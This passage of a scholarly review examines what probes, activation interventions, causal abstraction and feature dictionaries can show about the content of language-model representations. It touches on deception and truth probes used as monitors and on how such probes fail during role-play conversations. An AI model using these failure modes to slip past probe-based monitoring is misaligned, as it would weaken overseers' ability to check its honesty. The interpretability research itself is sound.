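s(corrected) = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A raw score of 0.5 would become 0.17 if τ were 0.4, and 0 if τ were 0.5 or more.

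They applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 pairs of images and texts. For each similarity measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure of similarity | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA, which compares the whole pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
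| Procrustes distance, which compares overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The neighbour measure counts how many of an item's 10 nearest neighbours in one model are also among its nearest neighbours in the other. The overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%, however large the models are. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them. They call this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis* and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. The remaining correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 may reflect some wider convergence, though they are much weaker than the original results suggested.

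Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain the dispute with a lattice of criteria for agreement, ordered from weaker to stronger. Under the Platonic hypothesis, representations agree at the top of the lattice, but the evidence for it, the overlap of neighbours, shows agreement only near the bottom. This suggests that the original evidence was too weak for the claim, even setting aside the problem of chance.

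Landau and Keren take the reanalysis to show that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. But correcting for chance doesn't address that problem, which arises even when correlations are perfect and not due to chance. The representations in two models could have exactly the same neighbours and distances, and we still wouldn't know whether either model had misrepresented a horse as a dog.

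In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's states have "alien" contents that don't match any human concepts, because its training differs so much from our own learning. Shared neighbours may be more relevant to this possibility. If text and image models group things in similar ways, the contents of their states are less likely to be peculiar to one kind of training. But people wrote the texts, chose the photographs and matched them, so some of the agreement may come from human interests rather than from the world.

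## What probes can establish

Much of the evidence about truth directions, harmfulness and the Othello board comes from probes. A researcher trains a probe on the activations h from one layer, taken either at a chosen word or averaged over all the words. If the label has several possible values, such as the parts of speech, a linear probe computes

P(label k | h) = exp(aₖ·h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ·h + bⱼ)

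where each label has its own list of weights a and its own constant b. With only two labels, this reduces to the σ formula for deception probes. Training lowers the average of −log P(correct label | h), usually with a penalty on large weights so that the probe relies less on accidents of the sample. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then scores the probe on new texts, by its accuracy, its loss or its AUROC.

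A probe's score depends on several choices besides the network. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only relative to a model, a location inside it, a definition of the property and a dataset. The definition mattered a great deal for Othello, where linear probes did badly when the property was defined as "black" or "white" but almost perfectly when it was defined as "mine" or "yours". The dataset can matter as much. Adding and subtracting vectors from one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of one collection of analogies (man is to woman as king is to what?) but less than 30% of a larger one.

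### What the probe learns for itself

A powerful probe might learn to do the task without revealing anything special about the activations. It could identify each word and look up the word's usual part of speech in a table that it memorised during its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this ability. In their *control task*, every word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever the word occurs, so "cat" might always be a verb and "the" always an adjective. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then define

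selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can memorise almost any labels. Even the linear probe got 71% of the arbitrary labels right, so we can't assume a linear probe is too simple to learn part of a task itself.

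Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. Linear probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that probes there rely more on identifying them. The scores for an untrained network fit this explanation. When they put untrained layers on top of ELMo's word vectors, a linear probe was still 96.3% accurate, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

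Random labels for words test for only one shortcut, and a probe that doesn't take it may still rely on some other property that tends to accompany the target. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the target property.

A control is more useful if it targets the shortcut that the probe is most likely to take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by identifying a state's position in the chain. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which leaves position as useful as before. All 50 main probes beat their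 controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, a difference that position alone can't explain.

Some researchers object to the idea behind control tasks. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that selectivity penalises a probe for memorising, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real labels. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the study, but the study's other results suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations cannot contain random labels. This objection is fair, because if the activations identify each word and each word has a fixed label, the activations already determine the label.

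An alternative is to measure how hard it is to extract the labels from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to send the labels to somebody who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorises a large table therefore has a higher total, because the table is part of its description.

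### Information that was already in the text

Pimentel and colleagues also have a more radical objection, which applies to probes of every kind. Let S be a sentence, R the activations that the network computes from it, and T the property that the probe predicts. The data processing inequality is a theorem that computation can lose information but never add any, so

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

Now assume that the network never produces exactly the same activations for two different sentences. This is a mild assumption, because an exact coincidence between long lists of numbers is extremely unlikely. It would then be possible in principle to work backwards from the activations to the sentence. Working backwards is a computation too, so by the same theorem

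I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R)

BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, whatever BERT has learned. The same argument applies to a network with random weights. In the street example, the reports determine whether the pavement is wet, so the full activations carry all 0.95 bits of information about wetness at any layer that keeps the reports distinct, even before training.

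Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. They also reject the usual preference for simple probes. Since a probe's average loss can't fall below H(T | R), the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate of the mutual information, however complicated it is. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode grammar or the probe has merely learned the task.

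The natural reply is that we care about the information that can be extracted in practice, not everything a perfect reader could extract. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, but most people can read only the original. Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments support this reply. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's activations must carry at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors. Yet in 6 of 11 languages, their probes extracted slightly less of that information from BERT. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from limited data, and call for a rigorous account of how easy information is to extract.

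They mention work by Xu and colleagues from 2020 as a possible exception to the lack of such an account. It defines *usable information* relative to a chosen class of readers, such as all linear probes:

usable information = lowest loss without the activations − lowest loss with them

where each loss is the lowest that any reader in the class can achieve. Computation can increase this quantity. Suppose the street model's activations contain a number r, which is 1 if it rained and 0 if not, and a number s for the sprinkler. A linear probe has to predict whether *exactly one* of the two happened. No linear rule gets all four kinds of day right. The best one fails when both happened, so it is right on 97% of days. If a later layer also computes the product rs, then a linear probe can use

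r + s − 2rs

which is 1 if exactly one of them happened and 0 otherwise. The probe is now right every day. The later layer contains no information that the earlier one lacked, but it has put the information in a more usable form.

This seems a good answer to the objection. Truth probes that succeed on a trained model and fail on the same model with random weights reveal something about training, even if the information was there before training. But a probe result is now relative to a choice of reader. Linear readers are a reasonable choice, since a network's later layers mostly begin by applying linear operations to the activations, and could probably read whatever a linear probe can. Interventions are needed to test whether they do.

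### Scores that mix the target with something else

Even a perfect score from a simple reader doesn't show that the score measures only the target. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity* (a different Klein from the one who wrote about linear formats), gives a short proof. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises the service. Let N be the same for the food. Now compare two scores:

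- s₁ = T
- s₂ = T + aN, where a is between 0 and 1

s₂ is at least 1 when T is 1, and at most a, which is less than 1, when T is 0. So s₂ ranks every review that praises the service above every review that criticises it, just as s₁ does, and both have an AUROC of 1. But rewriting only the sentence about the food changes s₂ and not s₁.

To find out how much this matters in practice, Klein trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in four settings, each with a target and one nuisance. Each setting had 70 standard probes, which differed in layer and fitting method. In the main condition, the nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training examples. Klein then measured how far the score moved when an edit changed only the nuisance, as a fraction of the gap between the two target classes. People had written the edits to the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the others. Klein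 kept only the edits that passed two other checks by language models.

The table gives the results for Qwen. Each range covers the probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to that of the best one.

| Target | Nuisance | AUROC of the best probe | Sensitivity to the nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.966 | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
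| Negative product review | First-person words | 0.993 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Negative product review | Words such as "not" | 0.992 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

For some service probes, changing the opinion of the food moved the score most of the way to the opposite verdict on the service. Across the two models, the sensitivity of equally accurate probes differed up to several-fold in three of the settings. Every accurate probe was fairly insensitive to negation. Accuracy was also a poor guide to sensitivity, with a rank correlation between the two that ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

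The sensitivity comes mainly from the probe's training data. In ordinary product reviews, first-person words are about equally common in positive and negative reviews, while words such as "not" are about twice as common in negative ones. Yet when each matched the target in 90% of the training examples, typical probes were more sensitive to first-person words (0.12 to 0.17) than to negation (0.05 to 0.06). When Klein trained probes on data where the nuisance and target were uncorrelated, edits to the nuisance changed the best probes' scores by at most 0.08 on average in the occupation and product settings.

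The network and its activations were the same in both conditions and only the probe's weights differed, so the mixture is in the probe. A network could have separate features for service and food, and a badly trained probe would add them together. So a probe that responds to a nuisance is not good evidence that the network fails to represent the nuisance and the target separately, and the probe's direction may not be a vehicle that the network uses at all.

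The restaurant reviews are a partial exception. Even with uncorrelated training data, editing what the reviews said about food shifted Qwen's service scores by 0.02 to 0.28, and the directions for service and food had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.83. Some of the overlap in this case may be in the activations themselves.

Researchers can reduce the problem with little effort. If they have labels for the nuisance, they can remove the directions that track it before fitting the probe. For gender in Qwen, this lowered the sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.07 with no real loss of accuracy. They can also choose the probe that does best on examples where the target and the nuisance disagree. This is only a stress test, since a score that tracked only the absence of the nuisance would pass it perfectly.

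Klein claims that AUROC is an unreliable proxy for insensitivity to a particular nuisance, not that probes are invalid. The study examined one named nuisance at a time, in linear probes of two fairly small models. It concerns what probe scores track in a text, not what the models compute with that information. The largest effects also rest on the least data, with 86 accepted edits to restaurant reviews and only nine equivalent Qwen probes. The exact figures may well change with more data, but the proof doesn't depend on them.

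### Readings that reverse during a conversation

A probe can do well on isolated questions and then fail partway through a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They supplied the answer "Yes" or "No" to each question and recorded the activations as the model read it, so they could score both the true answer and the false one. For a set of questions they calculated

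margin = Σ [score(true answer) − score(false answer)]

which is negative if the probe has the answers backwards overall.

Lampinen and colleagues began by telling the model it was opposite day and showing it two exchanges with false answers. The margin turned negative even for basic science questions. The probe had perhaps learned to detect the answer the model was expected to give, which is usually the true one. They therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions, so that the true answer was no longer always the expected one.

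The new probe also failed in longer conversations. In one, an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. After this conversation, the probe ranked false answers to related questions above true ones, although it still did reasonably well on unrelated science questions. Gemma had not written the AI's replies, but the researchers replayed the conversation as if it had. A conversation about consciousness had a similar effect whether they replayed it or let Gemma write its own replies.

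Lampinen and colleagues think the model is more likely to be playing a role than changing its beliefs. When they used a script in which two AIs argue about whether they are conscious, the scores flipped back and forth with the speaker, which is not how beliefs normally behave. Science-fiction stories clearly presented as fiction had much less effect.

If this is right, the direction may be about what is true *according to the current speaker*. That would match the truth as long as the speaker is an honest and well-informed assistant, as it is when most researchers train their probes. But the direction could also be about truth, with the model representing the facts incorrectly while it plays a role. The margins would be the same in both cases.

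The study used only a few conversations. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and slight in the 4-billion one, so it may grow with model size. Asking a question could also change the role the model is playing. The labels for consciousness are open to dispute, which makes the chakra conversation the better evidence. Even so, one clear reversal shows that a probe's accuracy on single questions doesn't guarantee its accuracy later in a long conversation. Lampinen and colleagues also found that pushing activations along a direction could have opposite effects on behaviour at different points in a conversation.

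### When a probe finds nothing

A probe may score low because of the test rather than the network. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, trained probes to detect which of two groups a sentence mentioned, such as men or women, or young or elderly people. They tested four kinds of group in each of six models with up to 7 billion parameters. When every sentence contained a marker such as "man" or "woman", the AUROC was 1.000 in all 24 cases. When only 30% of the sentences contained a marker and the rest had random labels, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, although the models had not changed.

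Some simple arithmetic explains most of the fall. Suppose a share α of the sentences contain a marker, and the probe recognises every marker and gives the unmarked sentences a score in between. Given one sentence from each class, the probe ranks them correctly if at least one contains a marker, and otherwise it is right half the time. So

AUROC = 1 − (1 − α)² / 2

When α is 0.3, this is 0.755. Under Hai and Li's assumptions, no probe, linear or nonlinear, can do better, and real probes do a little worse because they learn from limited data.

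If only 5% of the sentences contain a marker, the best possible AUROC is about 0.55. With 50 sentences per class, chance alone gives the AUROC a standard deviation of about 0.06. A model that distinguished the two groups perfectly would therefore often look the same as one that didn't distinguish them at all. Hai and Li recommend that an auditor in this position report that the test was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased.

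The perfect scores are also less informative than they look. A probe that separates "he is a doctor" from "she is a doctor" shows that the model registers the pronoun, not that it has a stereotype about doctors. Hai and Li found better evidence of stereotypes by training gender probes only on sentences with gender markers, then applying them to sentences about professions without markers. The scores separated stereotypically male jobs from stereotypically female ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87. However, most of their sentences came from templates, and paraphrasing them roughly halved the measured separation between the groups.

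A linear probe can also miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly. Lee and colleagues cite a recurrent network that encodes a word's position in concentric layers, like an onion. No flat boundary can separate an inner layer from the one around it, so a linear probe might find nothing even though the positions are perfectly distinct.

### Reading a probe result

Suppose a probe beats a well-designed control, hardly responds when only the likely nuisances change, and keeps working in long conversations. This is good evidence that the activations at that layer track the target in a form that a simple probe can use, on texts like those in the tests. That may be enough for someone building a monitor.

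A probe's success is also some evidence about content, because each test can rule out a rival interpretation. If a service score doesn't change when only the food changes, it isn't a measure of how much the reviewer liked the meal. But a probe can't distinguish between conditions that no test has separated, such as *the pavement is wet* and *it rained or the sprinkler ran*. It would also succeed equally well if the rest of the network ignored the information. Klein therefore treats passing such tests as necessary but not sufficient for the claim that a direction measures a concept.

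Before accepting a claim that rests on a probe, a reader can ask:

- Which model, layer, position in the text and dataset does the claim cover?
- What did the labels actually mark? "Deceptive" may mean only that somebody had instructed the model to lie.
- How well did the same kind of probe do on a control task, and on an untrained network?
- Which other properties went with the label in the training data, and does the score move when only those change?
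- Does the probe still work late in a conversation, or when the model is playing a character?
- If the probe found nothing, would the test have been able to detect the property if it had been there?

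## What interventions can establish

On the use view, a state's content depends on what the state must track for its use to explain the system's success. A probe can't show that the system uses the state. Suppose the street model's activations contain a number r, which is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't, and a number w, which does the same for wet pavement. A probe could recover rain perfectly from r even if the later layers used only w. To find out which number the model uses, a researcher has to change one of them and see whether the output changes.

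In *Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues distinguish three kinds of question, using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For refusal, the first question is whether certain activations go together with refusals. The second is whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, and the third is whether a certain change would have made the model refuse a specific prompt that it answered. Evidence that answers one of these questions doesn't answer the next. For example, activations might predict refusals without affecting them, because something in an earlier layer causes both.

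Joshi and colleagues think that claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt mostly can't be verified without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic about neural networks, because a researcher can run the same prompt both with and without an intervention, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. It is harder to know that the intervention changed only one concept.

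### Erasing a concept

Elazar and colleagues introduced *amnesic probing* in 2021. The idea is to remove the information about a concept from the activations and see what the network can no longer do. A researcher trains a linear probe for the concept, rescales its weights to a vector u of length 1, and deletes the part of each activation that lies along u:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

After a researcher deletes a linear probe's direction from the activations, a new probe may still succeed, because the same information can lie along several directions. The researcher deletes that probe's direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than a constant guess. The rest of the network then runs on the reduced activations. As a control, the researcher can delete the same number of random directions. If the network does much worse after the targeted deletion than after the random one, it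 probably used something in the deleted subspace.

That something may not be the concept. Suppose the street model warns people about slippery ground whenever w is above 0.5, and never reads r. A researcher who wants to know whether it uses rain deletes r, but a probe can still guess rain from w and be right on 93% of days. Repeating the procedure would delete w as well. A gentler method would subtract from w only the part that rain predicts. The pavement is wet on every rainy day and on 10% of other days, a difference of 0.9, which leaves

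w − 0.9r

This is 0.1 on rainy days, 1 on days when only the sprinkler ran, and 0 on dry days. No linear probe for rain can now achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. But the model has also stopped warning people on rainy days, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that it had been using rain.

If the researcher deletes only r, the warnings don't change, but the model still has excellent evidence of rain. The researcher therefore faces a trade-off between removing a concept completely and leaving other concepts untouched. Better data can ease this trade-off; for example, if the pavement were sometimes covered, and rain and wetness were uncorrelated in the sample, deleting r alone would be enough. Whether a concept has been erased also depends on the kind of reader, as does whether it can be decoded. The value 0.1 occurs only on rainy days, so a nonlinear reader could still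 detect rain perfectly from what remains.

### Adding a direction

*Steering* adds a vector v to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The vector is often the difference between the average activations for two sets of examples. While erasure tests whether the network needs something, steering tests whether more of it is enough to change the output.

Steering can change other concepts too. If two directions have a cosine of 0.65, adding one unit along the first also adds 0.65 units along the second. Klein found cosines of at least that size between the directions for service and food in restaurant reviews, so a model steered towards "good service" might write a warmer review because the steering also moved it towards "good food". A large α can also push the activations outside the range that ordinary text produces, where the model's response may reveal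 little about how it normally works.

Failed interventions are also hard to interpret. Joshi and colleagues note that steering along a probe's direction may have no reliable effect even when the probe is very accurate. The network might not use the information, it might read it from somewhere else, or the probe's direction might be a poor estimate of the one the network reads.

### Swapping a state between runs

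An *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching, replaces the activations in part of a network with the activations that part has on another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with landmarks. An experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations of one component, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activations in that component. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

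A researcher can also swap only the part of the activations along a direction v of length 1. With the saved run as the source and the altered run as the base,

h′ = h(base) + [v·h(source) − v·h(base)]v

*Causal abstraction* uses such swaps to compare a network with an algorithm, which here means a set of variables and rules for computing each one from earlier ones. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if we can assign each variable its own part of the network so that swapping a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as swapping its part in the network. The assignment is essential to the definition. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself tell us where the network represents each variable.

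*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a small task as an example. The input is four items, split into a left pair and a right pair. The correct output is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm computes L (whether the left pair matches) and R (whether the right pair matches), then checks whether L and R are equal.

| Run | Items | L | R | Output |
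|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A, A, B, C | Yes | No | No |
| Source | D, E, F, F | No | Yes | No |
| Base with L from the source | A, A, B, C | No | No | Yes |

If the network outputs "yes" after the corresponding swap, it can't have copied the answer from the source run, because the answer there was "no". The swap seems to have changed what the network encoded about the left pair but not what it encoded about the right pair. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

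A single neuron rarely plays the role of a variable like L, so researchers use distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activation space that makes as many swaps as possible produce the output the algorithm predicts. According to *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), a simple network trained on this task carries out the natural algorithm exactly, but only in representations spread over several neurons.

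For a use theorist, a successful swap is better evidence than a successful probe because it tests how the rest of the network uses the state. But the role it identifies may fit more than one content. In the street example, no swap could distinguish a variable for *the pavement is wet* from one for *it rained or the sprinkler ran*, because the two always have the same value. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, also treat a successful alignment as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a model implements the intended algorithm.

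### Paths that the network does not normally use

Makelov and colleagues argue that a swap can succeed by opening a path that is normally closed. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x through three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is always 0, so h₃ alone determines the output. If a base run has x = 1 and a source run has x = 5, swapping along the direction midway between h₁ and h₂ changes the base run's hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h₃ would have produced the same output, but this swap left h₃ unchanged. It used the difference between the inputs along h₁, which is *disconnected* from the output, to activate h₂, which is *dormant* on ordinary inputs.

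Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just as John gives something to someone. The correct next word is "Mary", and earlier research suggested that the model finds it partly by tracking whether the repeated name, John, came first or second. That research found no significant contribution from the neurons in layer 8, but Makelov and colleagues still trained a direction there so that swaps along it would change the model's preference between the names. They trained another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

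| What they swapped | Preference for the correct name removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All the layer 8 neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the layer changed the model's preference a lot, while swapping the whole layer barely changed it. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a part of it that doesn't affect the next step. The direction in the residual stream did much better on this test, so Makelov and colleagues regard it as a genuine representation of the names' positions.

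Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" because, they argue, the test would also classify h₃ in the small network as an illusion. Without its disconnected part, the direction for h₃ is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that a swap along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But Makelov and colleagues define swaps along vectors of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length restores the output to 5. The same happens with the supposedly illusory direction, because the network's output depends on only one direction. The example therefore doesn't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction between the two directions is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden space would make them exchange roles.

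Wu and colleagues also object that changing 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, when GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right and similar methods have reached about 85% elsewhere. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that removes half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. This is a good reason not to rely only on the number of changed answers.

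The remaining disagreement is about how to describe the layer. Makelov and colleagues accept that we could describe it as containing two representations of the names' positions whose effects normally cancel, but they find it implausible that many layers would be like this. On the use view, the choice between descriptions hardly matters, because two effects that always cancel can't explain any of the model's success. The effects do matter to someone who wants to edit the model. Makelov and colleagues show that a dormant path can also explain why editing a fact sometimes works in a layer that doesn't appear to store it.

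### The nonlinear representation dilemma

Distributed alignment search usually allows only rotations of a network's activations when matching them to an algorithm's variables. This may be too strict, since networks seem to encode some information nonlinearly. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, allowing any reversible map makes it possible to align any algorithm for a task with any network that performs it.

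The main assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same activations in a layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some setting of its activations that would produce it. The map can then work like a lookup table, identifying the input from the activations and storing the value of each of the algorithm's variables in a separate place. After a swap changes the combination of stored values, the reversed map can send the new combination to any activations that produce the output the algorithm requires, whatever the network would normally have computed.

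Sutter and colleagues trained such maps. With a nonlinear map, they reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on the matching task in a network with random weights. One algorithm for that task, which copied the first item, stayed near 50%, and they attribute this to the map being too small. They also perfectly aligned an algorithm for the Mary and John task with untrained Pythia language models of every size they tried, including sizes that don't learn the task even when fully trained.

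A successful alignment through an unrestricted map therefore provides almost no evidence about the network. Newman raised a similar problem for structural correspondence, and philosophers of computation have made similar "triviality arguments" about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. A strict map may miss what the network represents, but a flexible one may itself perform the computation attributed to the network.

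### What should restrict the map

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, and results from Sutter and colleagues give this restriction some support. In the largest Pythia model they tested, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, improving roughly as the model itself did, while a powerful nonlinear map succeeded throughout training. They say this inclines them towards linear representations, but that they cannot formalize the intuition. One possible justification, also used for linear probes, is that later layers could probably read what a linear map finds. This gives some reason to expect linear encoding but doesn't guarantee it.

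Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an added neuron that registers whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. The rest of the model doesn't use this neuron's output. The same layer also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two into one feature, so that copying its value from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" pushes the verb from "is" towards "are". It would then look as though the model used gender to choose the verb.

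The direction for verbs is active in ordinary use, unlike the dormant direction in Makelov and colleagues' example. The swap connects two things that are separate in the model. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that distributed alignment search also finds such "parasite features" in real models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

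The model's ordinary behaviour would reveal the mistake in the imaginary case, because without a swap the model still writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". The risk of being misled is greater when the two concepts usually occur together. Suppose the street model has a rain direction it doesn't use and a wetness direction it does, and both predict slippery ground. A map that combines them could make it seem that the model bases its warnings on rain.

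Another restriction is that a map must work on inputs unlike those used to train it. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. This restriction seems easier to justify than linearity, because it doesn't assume anything about how networks encode information. An explanation of how a network works should predict new cases, not just reproduce known ones as a lookup table does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also connects the choice of acceptable maps with generalisation and prediction.

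Generalisation doesn't exclude every parasite, since the unused gender neuron would respond correctly to new sentences too. A researcher therefore also needs to check that the map fails on an untrained network, and that the state's normal variation affects the output. Trying these checks on networks whose algorithm is already known would help. Sun and Toneva built 600 networks that detect whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list and others look for duplicates. All are at least 96% accurate, so their answers barely distinguish the two approaches, but comparing their internal representations separates them clearly.

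### Function vectors and concept vectors

Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model will probably answer "dirty". Earlier researchers found that a few attention heads drive such answers, and that the sum of those heads' outputs, called a *function vector*, can make the model perform the task in other contexts. One possible interpretation is that the function vector for this task represents the concept *opposite*.

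Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this on four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used seven relations, including opposites, translation, and cause and effect, and presented each as open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions. To find the heads that cause the model to answer correctly, they scrambled the examples in a prompt and measured how much restoring each head's usual output raised the probability of the correct word. To find the heads that track the relation, they looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts used the same relation, whatever the format. Summing the outputs of this second group of heads gives a *concept vector*.

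The two methods' top five attention heads did not overlap in any model, and their top 20 shared at most four. For one relation, the function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts.

Opiełka and colleagues then added the vectors to prompts that mixed two tasks, giving opposites in English and translating into French. For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B originally gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The table shows which word or symbol gained the most probability when they added a vector for *opposite*, and by how many percentage points.

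| Format that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French | Start of a French word for "sweet", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model begin an answer like "(a)", so it apparently encoded the answer format as well as the relation. Concept vectors produced similar answers regardless of the format they came from, although their effects were generally smaller than those of function vectors when that format matched the test prompt's. They also had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation. Restoring the outputs of the attention heads used to build concept vectors didn't bring back the correct answer in scrambled prompts, even when Opiełka and colleagues took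 those outputs from a different format.

Two explanations have been suggested. The concept heads may detect the relation while the function heads carry it out, or the concept heads may be a backup that the model rarely needs. A use theorist could ascribe content to the concept vector in either case. Even a spare tyre that is never used has a function, provided that this function explains why it is there. But no experiment has yet shown that training kept the concept heads because of such a function.

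A state can therefore cause the right output without being about the concept involved. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts may be specifically about opposites in that format, or it may work more like an instruction to produce a certain kind of answer. Finding no effect in one experiment also doesn't show that a state has no content, because another part of the network may compensate when researchers disturb that state.

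A state's effects on the output are better evidence of what it is about if they change with the task as its supposed content would require. The harmfulness direction's effects seemed to change this way in Zhao and colleagues' experiments on Llama, where adding it made the model refuse ordinary requests but answer "Certainly" when asked whether a request could cause harm. Likewise, a state about opposites should help a model say "sweet" when asked for the opposite of "salty", and "yes" when asked whether the two are opposites. Opiełka and colleagues' main steering experiments varied where the vectors came from but always asked for an open-ended answer, so they don't show whether the concept vector would also help with the yes-or-no question.

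## What feature dictionaries and their labels can establish

The list of features a sparse autoencoder produces depends on its training objective, and the features' names depend on which evidence people look at. The list can seem independent of our guesses about what the network represents because people name the features only after training.

Let h be the activations at one layer. The autoencoder turns them into a long list of feature strengths f, then tries to rebuild h from a few of them:

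f = ReLU(W·h + b)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, W, b and c are learned, and each d is a learned direction of length 1. Training lowers

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

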